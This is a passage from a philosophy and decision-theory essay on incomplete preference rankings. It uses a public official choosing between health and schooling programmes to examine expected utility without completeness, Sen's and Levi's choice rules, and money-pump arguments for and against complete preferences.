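Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the completeness axiom. In a passage that McCarthy and colleagues quote from the 1953 edition, they called it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is "appropriate or even convenient". They also mentioned that utility might have several components instead of being a single number, but did not develop the idea.

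The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in 1962, in the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real life, but that completeness was also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Duarte (2026) quotes this remark in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* to justify dropping completeness from a model of choice in quantum theory.

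Aumann's normative doubt about completeness is the one that matters here, because if completeness only described people badly, the official could still treat it as an ideal. Sen's fundamental reason for incompleteness supports that doubt, because if there is no exact rate of exchange between health and schooling, an official who lacks one is not making a mistake.

Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that Aumann looked for a single utility function, rather than a set, that respects the partial ranking. Such a function gives better lotteries a higher expected utility and equally good lotteries the same one. Any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 gives the official such a function. If one lottery is better than another, its expected utility is at least as high at both end weights and higher at one or both, so it is higher at every weight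 in between. No available option is better than one that maximizes such a function, which Aumann saw as the function's main merit.

However, the function also makes comparisons that the official has not made. At a weight of 0.5, it ranks B above A and ties A with E, and it doesn't show which pairs the official left unranked. In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann withdrew one of the paper's theorems as false in its general form. The theorem does hold for rankings defined by a finite number of linear functions, and the official's ranking is of this kind because the scores at the two end weights define it.

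### A set of utility functions

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) replaces the single utility function with a set of functions. It keeps transitivity, independence and continuity, but weakens completeness to the requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The outcomes must form a compact set, a technical condition that any finite list of programmes meets. A ranking then satisfies these axioms exactly when it has a multi-utility representation, which is a set of continuous utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

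The official's ranking is an instance of the theorem. For each w there is one utility function, which gives a programme its weighted score at that w. The official's rule for ranking lotteries is the definition of a multi-utility representation applied to these functions.

The proof is easiest to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) summarizes the central lemma for this case. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, so the difference between two lotteries is a list of changes in probability that add up to zero, such as ten percentage points less for C and ten more for A.

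1. Only the change matters, whatever lottery it starts from. Suppose p differs from q by the same change as p′ differs from q′. Then an even gamble between p and q′ is the same lottery as an even gamble between p′ and q. By independence, p is at least as good as q exactly when the gamble between p and q′ is at least as good as the gamble between q and q′. Since the first of these gambles is also the gamble between p′ and q, independence applied again makes this true exactly when p′ is at least as good as q′.
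2. Call a change favourable if it leads to a lottery that is at least as good. By independence, any favourable change stays favourable when it is made larger or smaller in proportion. By transitivity, two favourable changes add up to a favourable change. The favourable changes therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members.
3. By continuity, the cone contains its own boundary.
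4. A cone of this kind is exactly the set of changes that pass some collection of linear tests. Each test assigns a number to every outcome, multiplies it by the change in that outcome's probability, and requires the total to be zero or more. The numbers are utilities, and a change passes the test if it does not lower expected utility.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, uses the same geometric fact, the bipolar theorem, to argue that the family of utility functions comes directly from the ranking and doesn't have to be constructed by hand.

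If every pair is ranked, then for any change, either the change or its reverse is in the cone of favourable changes. The cone must then fill at least half of the space, so one test is enough to tell whether a change is favourable. If two lotteries are unranked, neither the change from one to the other nor its reverse is in the cone, which is impossible with a single test.

### How far the ranking fixes the weights

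The ranking determines a unique cone but not a unique set of utility functions. Multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or adding the average of two functions to the set does not change the ranking. Danan and colleagues show that two convex sets of functions represent the same ranking exactly when they generate the same larger set once we include all positive multiples, constants and limits. The official therefore needed to check only the two end weights, 0.4 and 0.7, to rank the programmes.

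The two end weights are not optional in this way. If the official ranked only the five programmes, a range from 0.35 to 0.7 would give the same results as a range from 0.4 to 0.7, because there is no switching weight between 0.35 and 0.4. But the two ranges rank lotteries differently. With a lower limit of 0.35, D would be better than the gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were 22% or less, instead of 36%. Anyone who knew how the official ranked all lotteries could calculate the range exactly.

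The theorem replaces one exact weight with two exact limits, but the official's own limits are rough. Someone who accepts incompleteness because well-being is an imprecise notion may find exact limits only slightly more believable than an exact weight. The set of functions is better understood as a simplified model of the official's judgement, and comparisons that depend on the precise limits deserve little trust.

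The theorem allows any set of utility functions, including ones that are not weighted sums of health and schooling. Danan and colleagues' main result shows when only weighted sums are possible. It generalizes John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' preferences into a ranking for society. The official can treat health and schooling as two individuals, each of whom ranks lotteries by its own expected score. Suppose the official ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever its expected health and expected schooling are both at least as high. Then the official's utility functions must be weighted sums of the two scores, up to a constant, with no negative weights. An official who accepts these conditions can therefore have an incomplete ranking only by using a range of weights.

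But the condition on expected scores is stronger than dominance between programmes with certain outcomes. An even gamble between (8, 4) and (4, 8) has the same expected scores as E, so the official would have to find the gamble and E equally good. An official who cared whether people have a balance of health and schooling would reject this and would need utility functions of another form.

The theorem needs more care if there are infinitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues study a weaker form of continuity, which varies only the probabilities in a mixture of two lotteries. They prove that this form is sufficient for a multi-utility representation if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but can be insufficient if the dimension is uncountable. The official can ignore this complication because five programmes give a space of four dimensions.

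### Two forms of continuity

The continuity axiom above is the closed form, under which a weak preference survives limits. Pattanaik and Xu's impossibility results require the open form, under which a strict preference survives small changes. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, uses a version of the open form called the Archimedean property: if p is better than q, then for any third lottery r, p mixed with some small chance of r is still better than q.

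The two forms are equivalent for a complete ranking that satisfies independence. When every pair is ranked, the lotteries that are not better than q are exactly those that q is at least as good as. The closed form implies that this set contains its boundary, so any lottery better than q remains better after a small enough change. If the ranking has gaps, the lotteries that are not better than q also include those unranked against it, and the argument fails.

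The official's ranking satisfies the closed form but not the open one. Suppose another outcome, X, scores 5.6 on both health and schooling, so it is worth 5.6 at every weight. A is worth 5.6 when the weight on health is 0.4 and more at every higher weight, so A is better than X. But a lottery that gives a 1% chance of C and otherwise A is worth 5.578 at a weight of 0.4, which is less than X, and 6.769 at 0.7, which is more than X. The lottery and X are therefore unranked. The same would happen with any smaller chance of C, because it would still lower the expected score at 0.4 below 5.6.

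Excluding 0.4 from the admissible weights would not help. A would then score more than X at every weight, but a 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C would still score less than X at weights between 0.4 and about 0.4055. A smaller chance of C would shorten this interval but never eliminate it.

Lotteries over the original five programmes produce the same effect, so it does not depend on X. X might also look contrived, since its scores match A's at exactly the lowest admissible weight. D is better than a gamble with a 4/11 chance of A and otherwise C, and the two tie at a weight of 0.4. If D carries even the slightest chance of turning out like C, it is no longer better than the gamble.

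### Why gaps rule out having both

Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that the same conflict arises for incomplete rankings in general. His theorem applies to a transitive ranking with at least one strict preference, on a space of options that is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces. If the ranking satisfies both the closed and the open form of continuity, it must be complete. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *Reformulating and extending Schmeidler's theorem*, understandably call the result striking, since two seemingly technical conditions together imply that a person can rank all the options.

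The example with X shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose a lottery that is better than X changes gradually until it is unranked against X. By the closed form, there is a last lottery before the change first produces one that is not at least as good as X. That last lottery can't be better than X, because by the open form the lotteries just after it would be better too. So if both forms held, every such change would have to pass through a lottery exactly as good as X.

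In the official's ranking, the only lotteries exactly as good as X are those with expected scores of (5.6, 5.6). Shifting probability from A to C never produces such a lottery, because the expected scores move in a straight line from (8, 4) to (4, 3), along which the expected schooling score never exceeds 4.

Dubra's 2011 paper applies this to lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose a ranking is transitive, satisfies independence and has at least one strict preference. If it also has any two of completeness, the closed form of continuity and the Archimedean property, it has the third. An official whose ranking has gaps can therefore keep at most one of the two forms of continuity. In the working-paper version, Dubra shows that independence turns these continuity conditions, which concern mixtures of lotteries, into the ones Schmeidler's theorem requires.

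*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2018) extends the result to infinitely many dimensions, although it needs a slightly stronger Archimedean condition for full completeness. Without the strengthening, the two forms of continuity still imply that if p is ranked against q and q is ranked against r, then p is ranked against r. This weaker conclusion excludes the official's ranking, since A and B are both ranked against C but not against each other.

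Someone could also read these results as an argument for completeness. If both forms of continuity are reasonable, the official should rank every pair. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2019), in *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets*, note that no observation could refute either condition, even in principle. Theorists can therefore easily accept both as harmless, and so accept completeness without arguing for it.

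The argument is only as strong as the case for applying the open form to an incomplete ranking. The open form is plausible because we expect a better option to be better by some margin, so a small enough change leaves it better. But A and X tie at a weight of 0.4, and the official ranks A higher only because every other admissible weight favours it. It therefore seems reasonable that even a tiny disadvantage to A should put X ahead at 0.4 and leave the two unranked.

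### Keeping the open form instead

The official could instead keep the open form and give up the closed one. Evren characterizes the resulting rankings. These are also represented by a set of utility functions, but one lottery is better than another only if its expected utility is strictly higher under every function in the set. Two lotteries are equally good if their expected utilities are equal under every function, and all other pairs are unranked. The set must be compact, so the official's range of weights must include its end points. Evren also needs an axiom to separate equally good lotteries from unranked ones. Under this axiom, p and q are equally good if there are lotteries arbitrarily close to p that are better than q and others arbitrarily close to p that are worse than q.

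Under this rule A and X are unranked, because they tie at a weight of 0.4. A is still better than an outcome with scores of (5.5, 5.5), and leads it by 0.1 at that weight. A lottery between C and A is also better than (5.5, 5.5) if the chance of C is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. But the closed form now fails, because A is better than every outcome with two equal scores below 5.6, such as (5.59, 5.59), yet is not at least as good as X, which these outcomes approach.

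Evren prefers the open form mainly because someone who maximizes any one of its utility functions never ends up with an option that is worse than another available one. The closed form doesn't guarantee this. An official who used only the weight of 0.4 would be indifferent between A and X and might pick X, even though the official's own ranking puts A above it. Evren proves that this problem affects every compact set of functions that represents an incomplete ranking in the closed form, unless the ranking has no strict preferences.

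Evren acknowledges that, with the open form, one lottery can do at least as well as another under every utility function, and better under almost all of them, without ranking above it. Evren thinks this drawback is reasonable if we treat the representation as an analytical tool rather than a normative claim. But the official wants the ranking to capture which programmes are better for people, which is a normative claim.

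Dominance alone, before anyone has chosen a range of weights, violates the open form. (8, 4) dominates (8, 3) because it has the same health score and more schooling. But if (8, 4) carries any chance of turning out like C, its expected health falls below 8 and it no longer dominates (8, 3). If the official used Evren's rule and admitted all weights from 0 to 1, the two would tie when health had all the weight, and the official would have to call them unranked. The official's own range avoids this because it stops well short of 0 and 1, but Sen's method starts from dominance, so an approach that can violate it is a poor fit.

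Evren also discusses a compromise by the economists Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, who keep both forms by applying them to two separate relations. Their strict preference has the open form, and they use it to define a weak preference that has the closed form. A could then be at least as good as X, but not vice versa, without A being strictly preferred to X. Evren asks which relation should guide a person's choices. If it is the strict one, the approach leads to the same choices as Evren's, and if it is the weak one, it leads to the same choices as a representation in the closed form. Separating the relations therefore only postpones the decision between the two forms.

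### The axioms a capability ranking keeps

A capability ranking built by the intersection approach should satisfy transitivity, independence and the closed form of continuity, but not completeness or the open form. Transitivity is the most secure, because it follows from requiring the same comparison at every weight. The closed form holds because the approach lets a programme rank higher when it ties at one weight and leads at the others. Independence depends more on how the official treats the scores. It holds because the official takes them as utilities and averages them. An official who cared about balance between health and schooling would have to choose different utilities before averaging.

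Some critics of these axioms argue that an agent with gaps in its ranking is open to exploitation, and others that independence gives the wrong answer for lotteries over unranked outcomes. If the axioms withstand these objections, the official can take expected values without a complete ranking, as long as they are calculated separately for each admissible weight and lotteries are compared only where the results agree. The results disagree for A and B, and the axioms don't determine which programme the official should fund.

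## Making a single choice when no option is best

The official has to fund a programme even though the ranking leaves five of the ten pairs unranked. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) calls this kind of pressure "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. He thinks they can still choose rationally, because a rational choice doesn't require a best option.

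### Maximal options

An option is best if it is at least as good as every available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be best. If A and B were the only programmes, both would be maximal but neither would be best, because neither is at least as good as the other. If the ranking is transitive and has no gaps, every maximal option is also best.

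Sen illustrates the difference between best and maximal options with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. In his version, the donkey can't rank the haystacks. Neither is best, but both are maximal and better than starving, so Sen concludes that the donkey should eat one of them. He finds the usual version, in which the donkey is indifferent, less interesting because an indifferent donkey loses nothing by taking either haystack.

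A transitive ranking of finitely many options always has at least one maximal option. The official can find one by starting with any programme and moving to a better one until there is none. From C, the official might move to D and then to A, and would stop there because nothing is better than A. By transitivity, each new programme is better than all the earlier ones, so the official can never return to one. Since there are finitely many programmes, the moves must end, and they can end only at a maximal option. An infinite list might have no maximal option, for instance if there were always another programme with slightly higher scores.

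The argument requires only a condition weaker than transitivity. Sen proved that a ranking has a maximal option in every finite set exactly when its "better than" relation has no cycles. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles, so it is sufficient.

The official can rule out C because the other four programmes are all better, and D because A is better. A, B and E are maximal, but none of them is best. D is unranked against both B and E, so it would be maximal if A became unavailable.

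### Treating unranked options as equal

The official could reach the same three programmes by counting every unranked pair as equally good. A, B and E would then all be best options, since each would be at least as good as every other option. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, traces this second reading of the rule to Sen. The two readings always give the same choices.

However, calling the options equal violates transitivity, because A would equal B and B would equal A+, yet A+ is better than A. Calling them equal is harmless when describing a single choice, but someone who reasons further from it might wrongly conclude, for example, that any small improvement to A should settle the choice in A's favour.

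Jitendranath uses a similar idea against Sen's version of the donkey, arguing that the harm of starving gives the donkey a reason to rank the haystacks equally, so the story isn't about unranked options. But the harm of starving shows only that either haystack is better than none, not that the two are equal. If adding a handful of hay to one haystack would still not settle the donkey's choice, the haystacks were not equal.

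### Levi's stricter rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Sen's rule allows too many options. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he defends a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which keeps an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one evaluation the decision-maker accepts. (The E refers to expected utility, not to programme E.) Under this rule, the official may choose a programme only if it is best at some weight on health between 0.4 and 0.7.

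| Option | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 4/7 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 6.29 | 6.8 |
| B | 6.8 | 6.29 | 5.9 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 6.2 | 6.29 | 6.35 |

Levi's rule leaves only A and B. B is best at a weight of 0.4 and A is best at 0.7, but E is never best, because at every admissible weight at least one of A and B is better.

A fair coin toss gives another argument against E. If the official funds A on heads and B on tails, the expected scores are (6.5, 6), while E has (6, 6). The coin toss gives more expected health and the same expected schooling, so it beats E at every admissible weight. So does any lottery between A and B that gives A a chance between 1/9 and 2/3.

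Sen's rule misses this because it compares options only in pairs. Suppose F is the sixth programme from the comparison of sets, which scored 6.4 on both health and schooling. F would be unranked against A and B, just as E is. But F would be ahead of both at weights between 0.54 and 0.59, so it would pass Levi's test, and no lottery between A and B could beat it at every weight. Sen's rule would keep all three of A, B and F, just as it keeps A, B and E. Levi makes the same point with bets on an event of unknown probability. One bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, a second does the reverse, and the third option is not to bet. At any probability, at least one of the bets is worth $5 or more on average, so not betting is never best. If the bets instead won $45 and lost $55, not betting would be best at a probability of one half. Every pair of options is unranked in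 both versions.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, shows how to identify such options, using a dispute over the Iraq War. George prefers staying the course to a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal to leaving at once. Tony has the opposite order. If both men place phased withdrawal, the apparent compromise, less than halfway up from their worst option to their best, it does not rank first under any weighted average of their evaluations. E is in the same position. At a weight of 0.4 it is a third of the way up from A to B, and at 0.7 it is a ninth of the way up from B to A. F would be more than halfway up at both weights.

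Levi's rule needs a small correction for ties. An option can tie for best at one admissible weight even though another option ranks above it, as in the earlier example of A and X. The official should therefore apply the rule only to maximal options.

### Choosing between the two rules

One argument for Sen's rule is that neither A nor B is better than E, so an official who funds E can answer a critic who favours either one. Sen's rule is also more consistent across sets of options. If E is acceptable against A alone and against B alone, it seems that it should be acceptable when both are available. This holds for maximal options but not for E-admissible ones, since Levi's rule allows E against either programme alone but forbids it when both are available.

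Levi accepts this, and the example supports him. The official who funds E can defend it against A only with a weight of 0.5 or less, and against B only with a weight of 2/3 or more, so the official must use a different weight to answer each critic. Levi argues that nobody should choose an option that is best on none of the evaluations they accept, just as nobody should judge a claim true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

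Levi describes a possible reconciliation, proposed by the statistician Peter Walley. If every lottery over the options is also available, the maximal options and the E-admissible ones are the same. Levi replies that such cases are the exception, and that if they were the norm nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. But the official needs only a coin toss to exclude E, because E is no longer maximal once the coin toss is an option. The two rules disagree about E only when the official can't use a lottery, for example because the law requires a reason for funding one programme over another.

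If the scores are right, Maria and Tom both do better by their own priorities with a coin toss than with E. Maria, whose weight is 0.7, expects 6.35 from the coin and 6 from E, while Tom, whose weight is 0.4, expects 6.2 and 6. E's defenders might object that the coin gives only a chance of a good result, while E is a balanced programme with a certain result. An official who values balance for its own sake has good reason to make this objection, but the utilities should then reflect that value, and with those utilities E might be best at some weight.

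Sen and Levi debated incompleteness in a 2004 issue of *Synthese*, Sen in *Incompleteness and reasoned choice* and Levi in his reply, *Amartya Sen*. Sen has since said Levi was right to insist that a big question remains about what to do once a ranking is incomplete. Their answers differ because Sen works from the ranking itself, while Levi works from the evaluations behind it.

Levi's rule is better for the official because the ranking came from a range of weights, and Sen's rule ignores part of what those weights imply. It is also better if there is one true weight that the official doesn't know. Whatever that weight is, E isn't best, and averaging over the possible weights gives the same result as using their mean, at which A or B is ahead. But some people reach an incomplete ranking without weights. Ashraf, who had to choose between saving Nineveh and saving a thousand lives, judged the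 two outcomes directly. If he has no ranking of lotteries from which a set of utilities could be recovered, he can't apply Levi's rule and can only look for a maximal option.

### Ways to settle what remains

The official still has to choose between A and B, and the simplest way is to pick one arbitrarily. In his 2016 lecture, Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't guide this last step. Bellanca and Biggeri object that a person who picks between unranked options is deciding without any criterion. They are right about the last step, but the official has reasons for rejecting C and D and for funding A or B rather than nothing. The official has no reason for funding A rather than B, and requiring one would mean requiring a complete ranking.

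Picking also commits the official to very little. Levi points out that choosing an admissible option doesn't mean judging it best. Someone who believed in one exact weight would have to choose consistently with it from then on, but an official can pick A without judging that the weight on health is above 4/7. That freedom can cause trouble when the official picks repeatedly, but picking is reasonable for a single decision that has low stakes or affects only the person choosing. It is harder to defend when an official picks on behalf of others, because residents can't tell an arbitrary choice from a biased one, such as funding A because a friend runs the clinic.

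A coin toss removes that suspicion if the official does it openly. It suits cases where people have equally strong claims and only some can benefit. It also treats those who would benefit from A and those who would benefit from B alike, which picking can't guarantee. Sen notes in his 1997 article that people may care about how a choice is made and who makes it, as well as its outcome. This can also count against a coin toss. The mother who can pay for only one twin's music lessons finds a coin toss repugnant, and people in a district might feel the same about its clinics and schools.

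The official could instead use a second criterion, such as cost, that counts only where the main ranking has a gap. Levi allows this and describes such criteria as expressing a secondary part of a person's values. One of his examples is to choose the option with the highest worst-case score. With this criterion, the official would choose B if Levi's rule had already excluded E, and E if the official had skipped that rule.

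A second criterion can also make choices depend on programmes that the official doesn't fund. Suppose A is the cheapest programme, B costs more and A+ costs the most. Between A and B, the official funds A because it is cheaper. If A+ becomes available, it rules out A, and the official funds B, which is cheaper than A+. Levi accepts such inconsistencies as a consequence of having no complete ranking. A second criterion is easiest to defend when it is minor and the official announced it beforehand. If cost matters a lot, the official should include it in the main ranking and give it a range of weights.

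Jitendranath prefers further inquiry to treating unranked options as equal whenever inquiry might make it possible to rank them. In one of his examples, a doctor is deciding whether to give Covid patients an unproven mixture of drugs with known risks while trials are still running. The doctor can't rank giving the drugs against withholding them, but the trials might settle which is better. Sen answers that advising someone to find more information evades the question when they have to decide now. The doctor does have to decide now, because waiting for the trial results means withholding the drugs in the meantime.

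The official can treat waiting as one more option. Suppose that a year's delay would reveal the right weight on health but reduce both scores of whichever programme the official then funded by a twentieth. If the weight turned out to be 0.4, the official would fund B and get 6.46, compared with 6.8 from funding B now and 5.6 from funding A now. If it turned out to be 0.7, the official would fund A and also get 6.46, compared with 6.8 from A now and 5.9 from B now. Waiting is therefore unranked against both programmes.

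Levi's rule would never choose this delay if the official applied it one weight at a time, because at any given weight the better programme now beats the same programme a year later. That is sensible if the weights stand for competing values, because then there is no right weight to discover. If the weights are guesses about an unknown fact, the official should put probabilities on them. If weights of 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely, funding B now has an expected score of 6.35 and waiting has 6.46, so the delay is worthwhile. Waiting is defensible when the incompleteness is tentative and the answer is likely to arrive before the delay does too much harm. If the incompleteness is assertive, waiting only postpones the benefits.

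Finally, the official can let the people affected decide. If the choice were about one person's life, this would often be the best method, since Maria would take A and Tom would take B, each following their own priorities. It is less reliable when deprivation has shaped those priorities, as with the exploited worker who has learned to be content. A district has to share one programme, so its residents would have to vote. A vote between A and B is safer than a vote on the weights, because the majority can't bring back C or D or remove the minority's weights from the ranking that the official will use next time.

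### Real dilemmas

Bellanca and Biggeri think that Sen's approach passes over the most important cases of incompleteness. A person faces a dilemma, they say, when she can achieve one thing she values only by losing another, and she can't rank the alternatives. In their main example, a person in Tibet can get work, education and health care if she publicly accepts the Chinese government's rules. If she openly follows the Dalai Lama, she keeps her cultural identity but is refused all three. This one decision determines almost everything else in her life, and they argue that Sen's method hides this by treating functionings as separate items.

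The example gives a good reason not to score each functioning separately and add up the results. But she can still compare the two lives as wholes. If she can't rank them, both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies only that she wouldn't be choosing a worse life by taking either. It doesn't imply that the loss is small or that she should feel comfortable about it.

Bellanca and Biggeri are right that this leaves out the wish of people in dilemmas to choose for reasons that make sense of who they are, even if those reasons don't show that one life is better. They suggest that a person may also value change itself, because it lets her experiment and learn. She might leave a maximal option for a second one that is unranked against it, and from there reach a third that is better than the second. For the official, this would mean moving from B to D and then to A. The detour is pointless in a single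 choice, since A is available from the start, but it could make sense in a life where some options appear only after others.

Jitendranath develops the point with the case of Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi camp whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. He calls a choice hard if no option is rationally justified, and he thinks that Sophie's choice must be hard if any choice is. Under Sen's rule it isn't, because both options are maximal. Jitendranath also argues formally that Sen's rule is incompatible with two principles: that hard choices exist, and that adding an option can't make a choice hard if it wasn't hard before and the choice between the new option and any option chosen earlier isn't hard either. The second principle isn't needed for a transitive ranking of finitely many options, because such a ranking always has a maximal option and Sen's rule alone then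 implies that there are no hard choices.

The objection therefore depends on whether Sophie really has no justified choice. Her situation would be terrible even if she could rank the outcomes, for instance because one child was already dying. The horror comes from what she must lose, so it isn't evidence that a gap in her ranking leaves her without a justified choice. If refusing to choose meant that both children died, Sen's rule would give her a reason to save one child but no reason to choose one over the other.

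## Making a series of choices without ending up worse off

An official who can't rank A and B may pick either, and if they make no other choice, they haven't passed up anything better. But officials make a series of choices, and even if the ranking permits each one, they can end up with something worse than they could have had. Some philosophers therefore argue that a rational person's ranking has no gaps.

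### A loss in two permitted swaps

Suppose the official has secured A+, which scores (8.2, 4.2). A foundation offers to replace it with B, which scores (5, 8). Neither programme is better, so the official may accept, and does. The foundation then offers to replace B with A, which scores (8, 4). A and B are also unranked, and the official accepts again. The official now has A, which is worse than A+ on both scores, and could have kept A+ by refusing to trade.

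Swapping A+ for B is an improvement when the weight on health is below about 0.54, and swapping B for A is an improvement when it is above about 0.57. Each range includes admissible weights, but no single weight makes both swaps improvements, and together they lose 0.2 points at every weight.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because someone could collect a payment from the victim at each round. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first example, from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract.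 After three changes he is back with his first offer and has lost $60.

The candidate prefers each new contract to the last, so he makes every trade by following his preferences. The official, by contrast, could refuse either swap without going against the ranking. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, and non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the victim could reasonably refuse at some step.

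Either kind counts against someone's preferences only if the person knows all the offers in advance, since losing to someone with better information is not a sign of irrationality. Foresight would protect the candidate from this dean, but Gustafsson constructs other series of offers that leave him worse off even with foresight.

Gustafsson accepts that the official's two swaps make a weak money pump. If the official takes B and keeps it, the foundation has only exchanged one programme for another, so the official has lost nothing. He therefore looks for a forcing money pump.

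### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The argument begins by trying to show that the official shouldn't give up A+ for B if an offer of A will follow.

1. An official who knows both offers in advance and makes both swaps has acted irrationally, because they end up with A when they could have kept A+.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, then at least one of the choices in it is irrational, unless the person's beliefs or preferences already were.
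3. Swapping B for A isn't irrational. By then A+ is gone, only the remaining options matter, and A and B are unranked.
4. So swapping A+ for B is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later. So swapping A+ for B is irrational even if the official would go on to keep B.

This caution protects the official from the two swaps, but Gustafsson then constructs a case in which the foundation can exploit it. The foundation announces four offers and will make each one only if the official has refused the earlier ones.

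| Offer | If the official accepts | If the official refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets (8.1, 4.1) | moves to offer 2 |
| 2 | gets A, (8, 4) | moves to offer 3 |
| 3 | gets B, (5, 8) | moves to offer 4 |
| 4 | gets (4.9, 7.9) | keeps A+, (8.2, 4.2) |

The official works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, (4.9, 7.9) and A+ are unranked, so the official might choose either.
- At offer 3, accepting gives B. Refusing might lead to (4.9, 7.9), which is worse than B, or to A+, which isn't better than B. The cautious choice is to accept.
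- At offer 2, the official is in effect choosing between A and B, and might choose either.
- At offer 1, accepting gives (8.1, 4.1). Refusing might lead to A, which is worse, or to B, which isn't better. The cautious choice is again to accept.

So the official takes (8.1, 4.1), although they could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. If the gaps in the ranking remain when the losses are larger, a longer series of offers can leave the official even worse off.

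Gustafsson's construction also needs two unranked options to stay unranked when either is made slightly worse. A+ and B meet this condition, so the official can't object on those grounds and has to reject one of the numbered steps.

There is a good reason to reject one of the premises. Suppose the official always keeps what they have when the ranking doesn't favour a change, and knows this. They could then swap A+ for B, certain that they would keep B, and end with a programme that isn't worse than A+. Step 5 still rules out the swap. Gustafsson anticipates this objection and replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the official believes, so the official's certainty can't weaken it. He is right about the logic, but anyone who thinks the swap is acceptable can conclude that one of the premises is false.

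Rabinowicz has suggested that step 2 is the faulty premise. In his example, as in the official's case, each swap is supported by an ordering the person hasn't ruled out, but no ordering supports both. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice in the series were irrational, nothing would guide the person away from completing it. The reply has some force, but it matters less if step 3 is wrong and the options the official has already turned down can guide the choice.

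### Remembering what one has turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) proposes that people with gaps in their rankings should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, an official who has swapped A+ for B would refuse A.

The rule also keeps the official from ending up worse off across the four offers. By offer 4 the official has turned down B, so the rule excludes (4.9, 7.9) and the official keeps A+. At offer 3 the official may therefore take B or go on to keep A+. At offer 2 the rule excludes A, because the official has turned down (8.1, 4.1). Under the rule, then, refusing offer 1 leads to B or A+. One of these is better than (8.1, 4.1) and neither is worse, so the cautious choice is to refuse offer 1.

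A rule like this would do harm if it sometimes made the official take the worse of two remaining options. Thornley shows that this can't happen if the official has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict their own later choices. Suppose the official has turned down A+, and the rule excludes one of the two remaining options because it is worse than A+. The rule could do harm only if the other option were worse still. Both would then be worse than A+, so an official who looked ahead wouldn't have turned down A+.

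Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which people stick to a plan they have adopted unless they prefer to leave it. He agrees that this rule would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. An official who planned to keep A+ had reason to rule out (4.9, 7.9) only because B was better. By offer 4, B is no longer available, so Gustafsson thinks the official no longer has that reason.

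At that point, an official could take (4.9, 7.9) or refuse it without going against the ranking. The rule settles only choices that the ranking leaves open, much as a preference for the cheaper programme would, and it prevents a loss. Thornley needs to show only that people with gaps in their rankings can follow the rule and have good reason to, not that breaking it is irrational. Gustafsson's argument shows at most that someone with gaps who ignores the past can lose, and such a person could stop ignoring it.

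Thornley also disputes a broader claim, which he finds in much writing on AI safety, that certain theorems prove that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by their own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such losses. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern them but assumes a complete ranking from the start. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they need premises that people can reasonably reject.

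Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so if his argument for completeness fails, he hasn't established the other axioms either. The official doesn't need his arguments for transitivity and independence, because the intersection approach already satisfies both.

### What Suzumura consistency blocks

Thornley's proof needs transitivity. Sen uses a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which requires only that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first.

 

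In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proves that when outcomes are certain, someone with a Suzumura-consistent ranking can't fall into a forcing money pump, even if they never look ahead. To force a trade at every step, the dean needs the candidate to prefer each new contract to the one before and also to prefer the first contract to the final one, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

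The condition doesn't stop the official from swapping A+ for B and then B for A. The official ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either, so the rankings contain no chain of the kind the condition rules out. An official who recorded unranked pairs as equally good would create such a chain and lose the protection against forcing pumps.

Thornley's rule can also lead to a worse choice when preferences aren't transitive. Suppose someone has judged A better than D and D better than C, but hasn't yet concluded that A is better than C. They give up A and must then choose between D and C. The rule excludes D, which they judged worse than A, but not C, which they haven't compared with A. They would have to take C, although they think D is better.

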